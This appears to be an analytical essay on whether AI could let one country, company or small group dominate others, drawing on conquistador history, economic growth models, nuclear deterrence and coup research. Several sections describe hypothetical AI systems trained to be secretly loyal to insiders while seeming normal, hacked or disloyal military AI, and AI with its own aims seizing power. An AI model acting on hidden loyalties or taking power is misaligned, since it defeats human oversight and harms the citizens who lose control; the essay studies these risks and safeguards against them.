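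The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that autocracies with more soldiers per inhabitant were less likely to become democracies. This seems to conflict with Andreski's expectation that a larger army would give ordinary people more power. But the two claims may concern different kinds of army, since a ruler who recruits millions of people for a foreign war needs the public's cooperation more than one who keeps a large professional force to control them.

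The success of unarmed movements is the strongest evidence that weapons are not decisive. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They argue that nonviolent movements attract more people and make soldiers more reluctant to shoot. But people may choose nonviolence where they already expect soldiers to hesitate, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Hariri and Wingender's 2025 graph combines violent and nonviolent movements, so it cannot show whether advanced weapons work equally well against both.

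Most of these protections failed together in Iran's revolution. The Shah had large oil revenues, American support and some of the most advanced aircraft in the world. Millions of people joined strikes and mostly unarmed demonstrations in 1978, and many conscripts deserted. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government fell the same day.

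## Whether a lead in AI could let one state or company dominate others

The Shah fell despite his advanced weapons, but in the early sixteenth century a few hundred men with a modest technical advantage took control of empires. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, cites the conquests by Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese governor Afonso de Albuquerque as evidence that an AI system might take over the world with only a moderate lead.

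### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

One of the four lessons Kokotajlo draws is that a conqueror can start with a tiny share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and most of Spain's strength stayed at home. He won largely through diplomacy. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

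Kokotajlo also argues that the technical advantage need not be huge. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. By analogy, an AI might need no new physical weapons, only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda.

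The other two lessons are that conquerors can succeed even if they know little at the start and fight among themselves. Cortés knew Mexico mostly by rumour when he arrived but ruled it two years later, so an AI that learns fast might not need to know much about the world at first. Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise take over while competing fiercely with one another.

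He claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and says that three cases prove nothing about AI. He is not a historian and had read little beyond Wikipedia when he wrote the essay. After Matthew Barnett and other readers stressed the importance of disease, he added that the argument might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories.

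Before reading a nineteenth-century account of Mexico and Peru, he wrote down what he expected to find, and he later scored those predictions in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that without smallpox Cortés would still have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly more than 50 percent, because Cortés had ruled through the emperor for months before the disease arrived. He also found that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Writing predictions down in advance is good practice, but he judged the answers himself and relied on one old book.

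### What the history leaves out

Albuquerque's victories are Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection about disease, since no epidemic helped him the way smallpox helped Cortés, but he captured ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the region's strategic ports by 1513. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

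Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes, which is hard to accept if we count Portuguese expeditions after Albuquerque. Kandy destroyed three Portuguese armies, and Ndongo also held out against Portugal. The famous cases show that a small force can win, but estimating how often would require a list of every attempt.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions, drawing on J. C. Sharman and the historian Matthew Restall, objects that the Spanish "conquests" were partial. Cortés and Pizarro used local allies to bring down new and unpopular empires, and for a long time most people in the region remained outside Spanish control. The Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, held out better. Kokotajlo replies that the key moment is when the losers miss their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if full control takes another century. This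 is a sensible way to think about an irreversible loss of power, but it makes conquests hard to date. The Incas could still besiege Cuzco four years after Pizarro arrived, so they may still have had a realistic chance to expel the Spanish then.

Readers also asked Kokotajlo why small forces don't take over countries now. One reader answered that modern armies need so many supplies from home that conquest costs more than it brings in. Kokotajlo suggested that foreign-backed coups might be a modern equivalent, because a few outsiders with money and information can still change who wins a local struggle.

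### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo's cases suggest that an actor can have such an advantage without being more powerful than everyone else combined. Recent work discusses two main ways to gain one: growing much richer than everyone else, and escaping the threat of nuclear retaliation.

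Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the economic argument. Countries now grow at rates that do not depend much on their size, so a country eight times as large as another tends to stay eight times as large. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can, might change this. A country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. If its growth rate rises in proportion to its output, then

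Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t the number of years and k a constant. Take two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01. At first the larger grows by 2 percent a year and the smaller by 1 percent. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and 2. A lead of 2 to 1 has become a lead of about 50 to 1. The formula reaches infinity in year 50, so real growth would have to slow before then.

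Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the countries outside the United States, which produce about three-quarters of the world's output, could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70 percent, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise from 25 percent would exceed 100 percent, so the comparison only works if it applies to the ratio of American to foreign output. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 percent. However, Britain's rise took generations, and its share fell again as other countries industrialised.

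The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. This would also lose it a great deal of money, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. For example, an American AI might earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but that would leave Germany with the robots.

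Forethought concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only with a determined effort to block copying. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, act as a bloc and extend their chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to get harder anyway, because once AIs do the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

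A single company would find domination much harder. Forethought considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, compared with about $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. But Forethought estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. Forethought now finds faster doubling more plausible, but still thinks the company would be unlikely to overtake the rest of the world. The government would also have nine months to notice and step in. The East India Company did not face this obstacle because it built its army thousands of miles from London and held a royal charter.

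### RAND's simulations of a head start

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economies competing after AGI arrives. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which improves the AI further, and the profits pay for more computing hardware. Copying and slow construction make it harder for the leader to pull ahead. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

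| Length of head start | Investment adjusts quickly | Investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A head start eight times as long raises the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. Other assumptions matter far more, above all whether better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI. Without that effect, the leader's technical lead tends to shrink. Sytsma let this tendency range from shrinking at 30 percent a year to growing at 50 percent a year, with every value equally likely, so the lead tended to grow in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Roughly 78 percent of the runs in which the lead tended to grow ended in such a gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

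Sytsma uses the percentages in the table to show what could happen under deep uncertainty. They should not be read as probabilities, because a different range for that one assumption would change them greatly. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that the AI does what its owners want. Sytsma points out that great wealth does not by itself amount to domination, because turning it into political control depends on institutions, deterrence and choice.

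The model is more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. Sytsma tested policies that begin once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. The strongest package combined controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's building of hardware. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without a self-feeding lead, but in only 12 percent with one.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

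Unlike the Aztecs, who could not destroy Seville in return for an attack on Tenochtitlan, a nuclear-armed state today can destroy an attacker's city even if its economy and army are much weaker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told 80,000 Hours that this ability to retaliate is a key check on technologically powerful states.

In the same interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he and Nikita Lalwani argued that an attempt at dominance would be a huge gamble even if a first strike were 95 percent effective. If the victim had 300 warheads, 15 would survive. If missile defences then stopped four out of five, three would still get through, and the attacker could lose three cities.

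Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could leave a nuclear-armed state unable to deter an attack by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy the fixed silos before they could fire, and intercept whatever was left. Pimpale argues that this has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If, for example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can overwhelm the attacker's shield by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the defender has no comparable AI, the attacker can add interceptors for less than the defender spends on missiles. Cheap satellites and underwater drones could also track submarines.

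A tenfold cost reduction is difficult to get from automating office and engineering work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, and a tenfold reduction would require cutting this remainder by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Part of that cut is realistic, because the remainder includes engineers' pay, and component suppliers employ engineers too. But it also includes metal, fuel, testing and technicians' work, and Pimpale does not count on better robots.

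An attacker would also need years to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and rivals would see the launches. They could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI projects or put their forces on higher alert. Pimpale warns that such reactions could raise the risk of war before anyone is able to win one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race for AGI dangerous in itself for a similar reason. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets them first.

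Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect every country. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some others have a nuclear-armed ally, but they depend on its willingness to risk its own cities for them. Winter-Levy adds that nuclear weapons do not stop strong states from coercing weaker ones in lesser ways. A state with a large AI lead might therefore be unable to conquer Russia but still able to dictate terms to many countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector, as Portugal did to merchants in the Indian Ocean.

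### How large the lead is now

The best public evidence on the size of the lead comes from comparing closed models, which companies offer only as a service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking and other cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for the cyber gap, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company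 Z.ai.

The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on published questions, so the private tests are probably more reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi-K3's maker, Moonshot AI, published those results itself, so they also call for caution.

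These figures all describe released models, so the true gap could be larger if American companies don't release their best ones. The gap between the leading American companies is often only a few months, and the leader has changed several times. No company has anything like the monopoly in Forethought's example.

### A lead of months compared with a lead of years

Even the leading military powers usually adopted a new weapon five to ten years after its first user. Four months seems trivial beside that. But the size of a lead depends on how much changes during the delay:

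gap in capability = pace of progress × delay

The four-month delay in AI corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Sytsma cites research estimating that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. The last row below assumes it would be five times as fast.

| | Pace of progress | Delay | Gap |
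|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, late nineteenth century | 1 new type every 5 years | 5–10 years | 1–2 types |
| AI, early 2026 | 2 points a month | 4 months | 8 points |
| AI with progress five times as fast | 10 points a month | 4 months | 40 points |

With faster progress, the same four months would put the follower five such steps behind instead of one. This assumes the follower still needs four months to catch up. If its own AI let it copy five times as fast, the delay would fall to about 24 days and the gap would return to 8 points. A short lead becomes more valuable only if progress speeds up more than copying does, which could happen if only the leader had automated its research.

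The leader would also have to use its advantage within those months. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a gap of a few months is nearly meaningless militarily. Suppose the follower gets a new model four months after the leader, but its army needs two years to put the model into service while the leader's needs four. The follower would then have it in the field 20 months earlier. A company can put a new model to work much faster than an army can, so a short lead may matter sooner in hacking or AI research than on a battlefield.

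### Chips, allies, disease and strategy

Copying a model is far easier than copying a rifle, since anyone can download an open-weight model in hours. But running millions of copies takes large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. The chips resemble the cartridges that African armies could seldom make for themselves. Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A lead in hardware could therefore last for years even if a lead in models lasts only months.

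But the leader depends on hardware that it cannot make alone. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and Forethought notes that the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could do without ASML. Data centres are also large, fixed targets. Unlike the knowledge of how to cast cannon, they could be bombed, though an opponent that did so would risk starting a war.

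Local allies were essential to Cortés and the East India Company, and a leader in AI would probably need partners too. It already has some, because foreign governments and businesses that use its models come to rely on it. Paul MacDonald's argument that conquerors benefit from long-standing ties would apply to these relationships. But the partners would also gain skills and equipment, as Indian states did when they hired European officers, and could use them to resist. They could also choose between suppliers while several companies and two large countries compete. One of Kokotajlo's readers points out that peoples in Brazil and Africa sometimes played Europeans against each other.

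Most Spaniards were already immune to smallpox, and no group has a comparable advantage today. AI could help someone design a new disease, but no one would be immune to it, so the attacker would have to secretly protect its own population in advance. The exception would be an attacker that was itself an AI and did not need people. If disease was the main reason the Aztecs fell, as Barnett argued, the conquest of Mexico is less relevant to a human group with an AI lead than Kokotajlo supposes.

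The main difference between AI and earlier weapons is that AI might supply strategy as well as force. Muskets did not help Cortés choose his allies. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt to it as a source of power alongside weapons and resources. If Kokotajlo is right that the Spaniards won partly because they had seen such conquests before, an AI that could plan and negotiate better than any human adviser might provide a similar advantage.

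Unlike the Incas, governments today know how Cortés and Pizarro won, watch each other's AI companies closely, and can consult models that are only a few months behind the best. They would be much harder to surprise, as long as they judge the leader's abilities roughly correctly.

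## Whether AI could let a few people dominate their own society

A government can guard against a foreign rival's AI and still be vulnerable to the people who control its own AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay for both, and any of these people could refuse. If AI did their work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to rule with almost no one else's consent.

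Researchers call this outcome power concentration, meaning that a small group can get what it wants even if everyone else resists. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it extreme only if AI helps the group gain power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes too entrenched for anyone to reverse, so a dictator whom the army overthrows after ten years would not count.

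### Coups with fewer plotters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group seize a government without the help that earlier plotters needed. Anyone planning a coup now has to recruit officers, any of whom may report the plot. If each recruit had a 2 percent chance of reporting it, a plot with 100 recruits would have a 13 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 90 percent for a plot with five. AI that did the work of the other 95 would make coups harder to prevent even if it gave the plotters no better weapons.

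In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Forethought researcher Hadshar describes several ways AI could let a few people dominate their own society. In the most overt one, an army replaces some of its soldiers with autonomous systems, perhaps in a hurry because a rival country is doing the same. The designers make these systems obey the head of state, even when the orders are illegal. Once the systems make up enough of the army, the head of state can ignore a court or cancel an election without needing any soldier to agree.

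In another route, insiders at an AI company train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to behave normally. The company uses that model to help build the next one, which can inherit the loyalty. The government then buys the company's models for its offices and its army, where they could eventually help the insiders take over. Inspectors would struggle to find the loyalty if the company had much better AI than they did. A group with a large lead in hacking could skip these steps and take over or disable many military systems at once.

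The most speculative route needs no control over the army at the start. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A few people with sole access to the best AI might have an AI workforce at least that large, and could use it to design weapons in secret or to outmanoeuvre a government. Hadshar concedes that this sounds like science fiction.

Plotters would not have to automate the entire army. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that this happens because officers want to avoid fighting one another, so each backs the side he expects the rest to back. A modest automated force could therefore be enough if it made the plotters look certain to win.

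South Korea shows how much human reluctance can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Members climbed over fences to get in, and within three hours they had voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. Machines that carried out orders immediately might have closed the building before the vote.

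### Who controls an automated army

Advanced weapons have not made autocrats safer from military coups, but machines that only the ruler controlled might. If Hosni Mubarak had controlled automated tanks in 2011, he could have sent them into Cairo without his generals' consent.

He would then have depended on the people who write, update and repair the software. They are far fewer than soldiers, so a ruler can watch them more closely and pay them better, but each of them can do much more damage. Suppose a ruler needs at least 500 of his 1,000 guards, and each guard independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order. About 100 refuse, and the ruler is safe. He then replaces the guards with 1,000 copies of one AI system, which has a 10 percent chance of disobeying because it has been hacked or is secretly loyal to someone else. On average 900 still obey, but there is now a 10 percent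 chance that none do. Real soldiers fall between these two cases, because each one's decision depends partly on what he sees the others do.

If the developer controls the system, the company's leaders can veto the ruler's orders or replace him. The Maratha rulers of India had a similar problem with their European officers, many of whom accepted the East India Company's offers when war began in 1803. But those officers left one at a time, and the guns and Indian soldiers stayed behind. A developer might be able to switch off or redirect every machine on the same day. Stead and Hobbs see a recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how the risks of concentrated power will emerge.

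Automation would therefore take the power to refuse away from soldiers and might give it to a few engineers and executives. Most citizens would be worse off, because conscripts come from every part of the country and have relatives in the crowd, unlike a company's engineers.

### If people's work loses its value

People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither could run without their work. By their figures, about 60 percent of American national output goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so most people influence what the economy produces by earning and spending money. If AI does the work instead, companies that keep humans in charge will lose customers to those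 that don't, and governments will fear falling behind other governments. Each decision to hand control to AI makes sense to whoever makes it, but together these decisions leave people with little influence.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on how this changes the incentives of the powerful. Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000. With taxes at 30 percent, the state gets back $150,000. If AI does most skilled work and schooling raises her earnings by only $100,000, the state gets back $30,000, a loss of $70,000. An elected government would still have to please voters, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

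In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar says that everyone has labour to sell and nobody can take it away from them. But the forced miners of Peru and rubber collectors of the Congo had theirs taken for years. Rulers' need for workers gave people bargaining power mainly where they could leave, strike or rebel. AI would remove that bargaining power and the weaker protection that some forced labourers had, because a ruler with no use for people's work resembles a conqueror who wants only their land.

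The historical evidence that dependence led to rights is too weak to support the argument. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Yet Prussia conscripted its men for a century without giving them equal votes. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on schooling, but she found that governments often expanded primary schools after internal rebellions to teach children obedience. These governments acted as much from fear of their people as from a need for skilled workers. AI that could predict and stop unrest would also reduce that fear.

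### Oil states as a precedent

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives off oil or similar wealth. Its rulers collect little tax, so they have less reason to offer representation in return, and they can pay soldiers and powerful families to stay loyal. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both treat these countries as a preview of a state that lives off AI.

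Scholars disagree about how harmful oil is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Qatar's ruling family shares little power but gives citizens free schooling, free health care and well-paid public jobs. The foreign workers who make up most of the population get far less. Qatar fits the claim that rulers who don't need taxes keep power to themselves, but it is a much weaker example of such rulers neglecting their citizens.

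In some ways AI could leave people weaker than oil does. Rulers of oil states still need people to run ministries, guard palaces and pump the oil, whereas AI might do this work itself. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, which helped bring down the Shah. Oil states also sell to countries where people earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, those customers would be gone, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually go into running and expanding AI systems.

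Other differences favour citizens. Several companies compete to sell AI, whereas a country's government usually owns its oil. The United States, which leads in AI, has been a democracy for much longer than most oil states have existed. AI might also make it cheaper to support everyone. If a decent living for everyone takes 40 percent of a country's output now, it would take only 4 percent of an economy ten times as large. Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that AI businesses could outbid people for land and energy, which would raise the cost of a decent living.

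### Elections that decide less

Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, political parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the candidates selected are friendly to those companies. Most people live on state payments and vote for whoever offers the most. A small group decides foreign policy and where to invest.

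Voters might not notice, because they would get their news and advice from AI systems that lean towards their makers' interests, whether or not anyone intended them to. The UK's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford found in June 2026 that AI systems were better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds. But the scenario assumes that all the systems lean the same way. Rival companies have different interests, and a journalist could put the same question to several of their models and compare the answers.

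A dictatorship that relied on AI might outlast earlier ones. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind countries that were run differently, but a single world government would have no rivals. Dictators also die, but Hadshar suggests that AI might go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, or hold several powers to a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources. She adds that this may be technically impossible.

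### Why power might stay spread out

The best-known argument against this is that institutions change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicted that AI would take decades to transform economies, because organisations need far longer to change how they work than researchers need to invent a method. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon AI has large effects. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but the clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Taking control of a country would involve open-ended tasks, such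 as persuading its generals to stand aside.

Slow adoption of AI would give courts and parliaments time to respond. It offers less protection against a small group that adopts AI much faster than everyone else, which is the group most likely to attempt a coup. A company can reorganise itself in months, while a parliament may take years to pass a law in response.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If everyone can use AI that is nearly as good as the best, no small group has a large advantage. But access can end abruptly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Open-weight models protect access better, because nobody can recall a copy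 that someone has already downloaded. Running them at scale still takes hardware, though, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company running ten million copies of a model would still have a large advantage over a citizen running one.

Courts and elections have a strong record of preventing takeovers. As 80,000 Hours notes, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and most powerful people would have a great deal to lose from one. But courts have no troops of their own, so they depend on soldiers and officials to accept their rulings. A South Korean court could remove a president because they did, but a ruling against a leader whose machines obey only him might have no effect.

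In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that people would fight back long before that point. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and include only the feedback that makes things worse. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI and other issues in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

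His examples make resistance seem likely, but not all of them suggest it will succeed. Britain sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and hanged more than a dozen of them. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers. If AI could have written the scripts, their strike would not have worked.

AI might also help citizens monitor people in power. Journalists and auditors could use it to search records that nobody has time to read, and Hadshar hopes it will let large numbers of people coordinate more quickly. She admits that plotters could use the same tools. These uses are largely untested, and they would probably help most while people's work is still valuable, because even well-organised citizens need something to bargain with.

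### Safeguards with and without precedents

Most of the proposed safeguards adapt older ways of dividing power. The table pairs some of them with their closest historical counterparts.

| Proposed safeguard | Historical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Military AI that follows the law and refuses illegal orders | Soldiers' oaths to a constitution |
| Contracts that stop one company from controlling a government's AI | Separate forces under separate commanders |
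| Access to the best AI for legislators and auditors | The English Parliament's control over the army after 1689 |
| Openness about what AI can do, and protection for whistleblowers | A free press and public records |
| Tests for secret loyalties | None |
| Training that decides what a force will and will not do | Only partial, in drill and indoctrination |

The older versions of these safeguards did not always work well. Rulers who split their forces to prevent coups often made them weaker in war. An oath worked only if the soldier recognised an illegal order and had the courage to refuse it. An AI system would not need courage to refuse, and it would have no family that someone could threaten. But its designers would have to decide in advance which orders count as illegal, and every copy of the system would share any mistake they made.

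Testing for secret loyalties is new. Rulers could not look inside a guard's head, so they relied on informers who watched what he did and said. Auditors can study how a company trained an AI model, examine its internal workings and put it through thousands of staged situations. The need for such testing is also greater than it was with guards, because one disloyal model could be copied into every regiment.

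Hadshar warns in her interview with Qureshi that a safeguard against one group can strengthen another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Even tests for secret loyalties have this drawback, because they might expose a shutdown mechanism that a well-meaning company had hidden in case a government misused its systems. Giving several branches of government access to the best AI carries less of this risk than putting one powerful overseer in charge.

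### A tool with aims of its own

Most of the mechanisms described so far depend on AI doing what somebody wants. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems are becoming centres of power themselves, and that laws wrongly treat them as products or infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues think people could hand power to AI without a dramatic revolt, by leaving it more decisions than they can follow or check.

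No past conquest or dictatorship involved a weapon that could take power for itself, as an AI might. Muskets and atomic bombs have no aims, so whoever controlled them gained from them. The nearest precedents are armed servants who overthrew their rulers. The Mamluks began as enslaved soldiers whom Egypt's sultans bought abroad, partly because foreigners had no local ties and seemed more loyal. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took power, and they ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. But the Mamluks had motives that other people could understand, and they needed Egypt's farmers to feed them, while an AI that took power might not need anyone.

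Hadshar notes that would-be dictators may hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them. That fear would only partly protect everyone else. If a plot had a 50 percent chance of overthrowing the government, and one in five successful plots left the AI in charge, the plotter would have a 40 percent chance of ruling. He may find those odds acceptable, but his fellow citizens would have a 50 percent chance of losing their government to him or the AI. He would also have to hide his plans from the engineers and officials best able to notice that the AI had aims of its own. If he won, he would depend on a system he could not check alone, and he might not know which of them was in charge.
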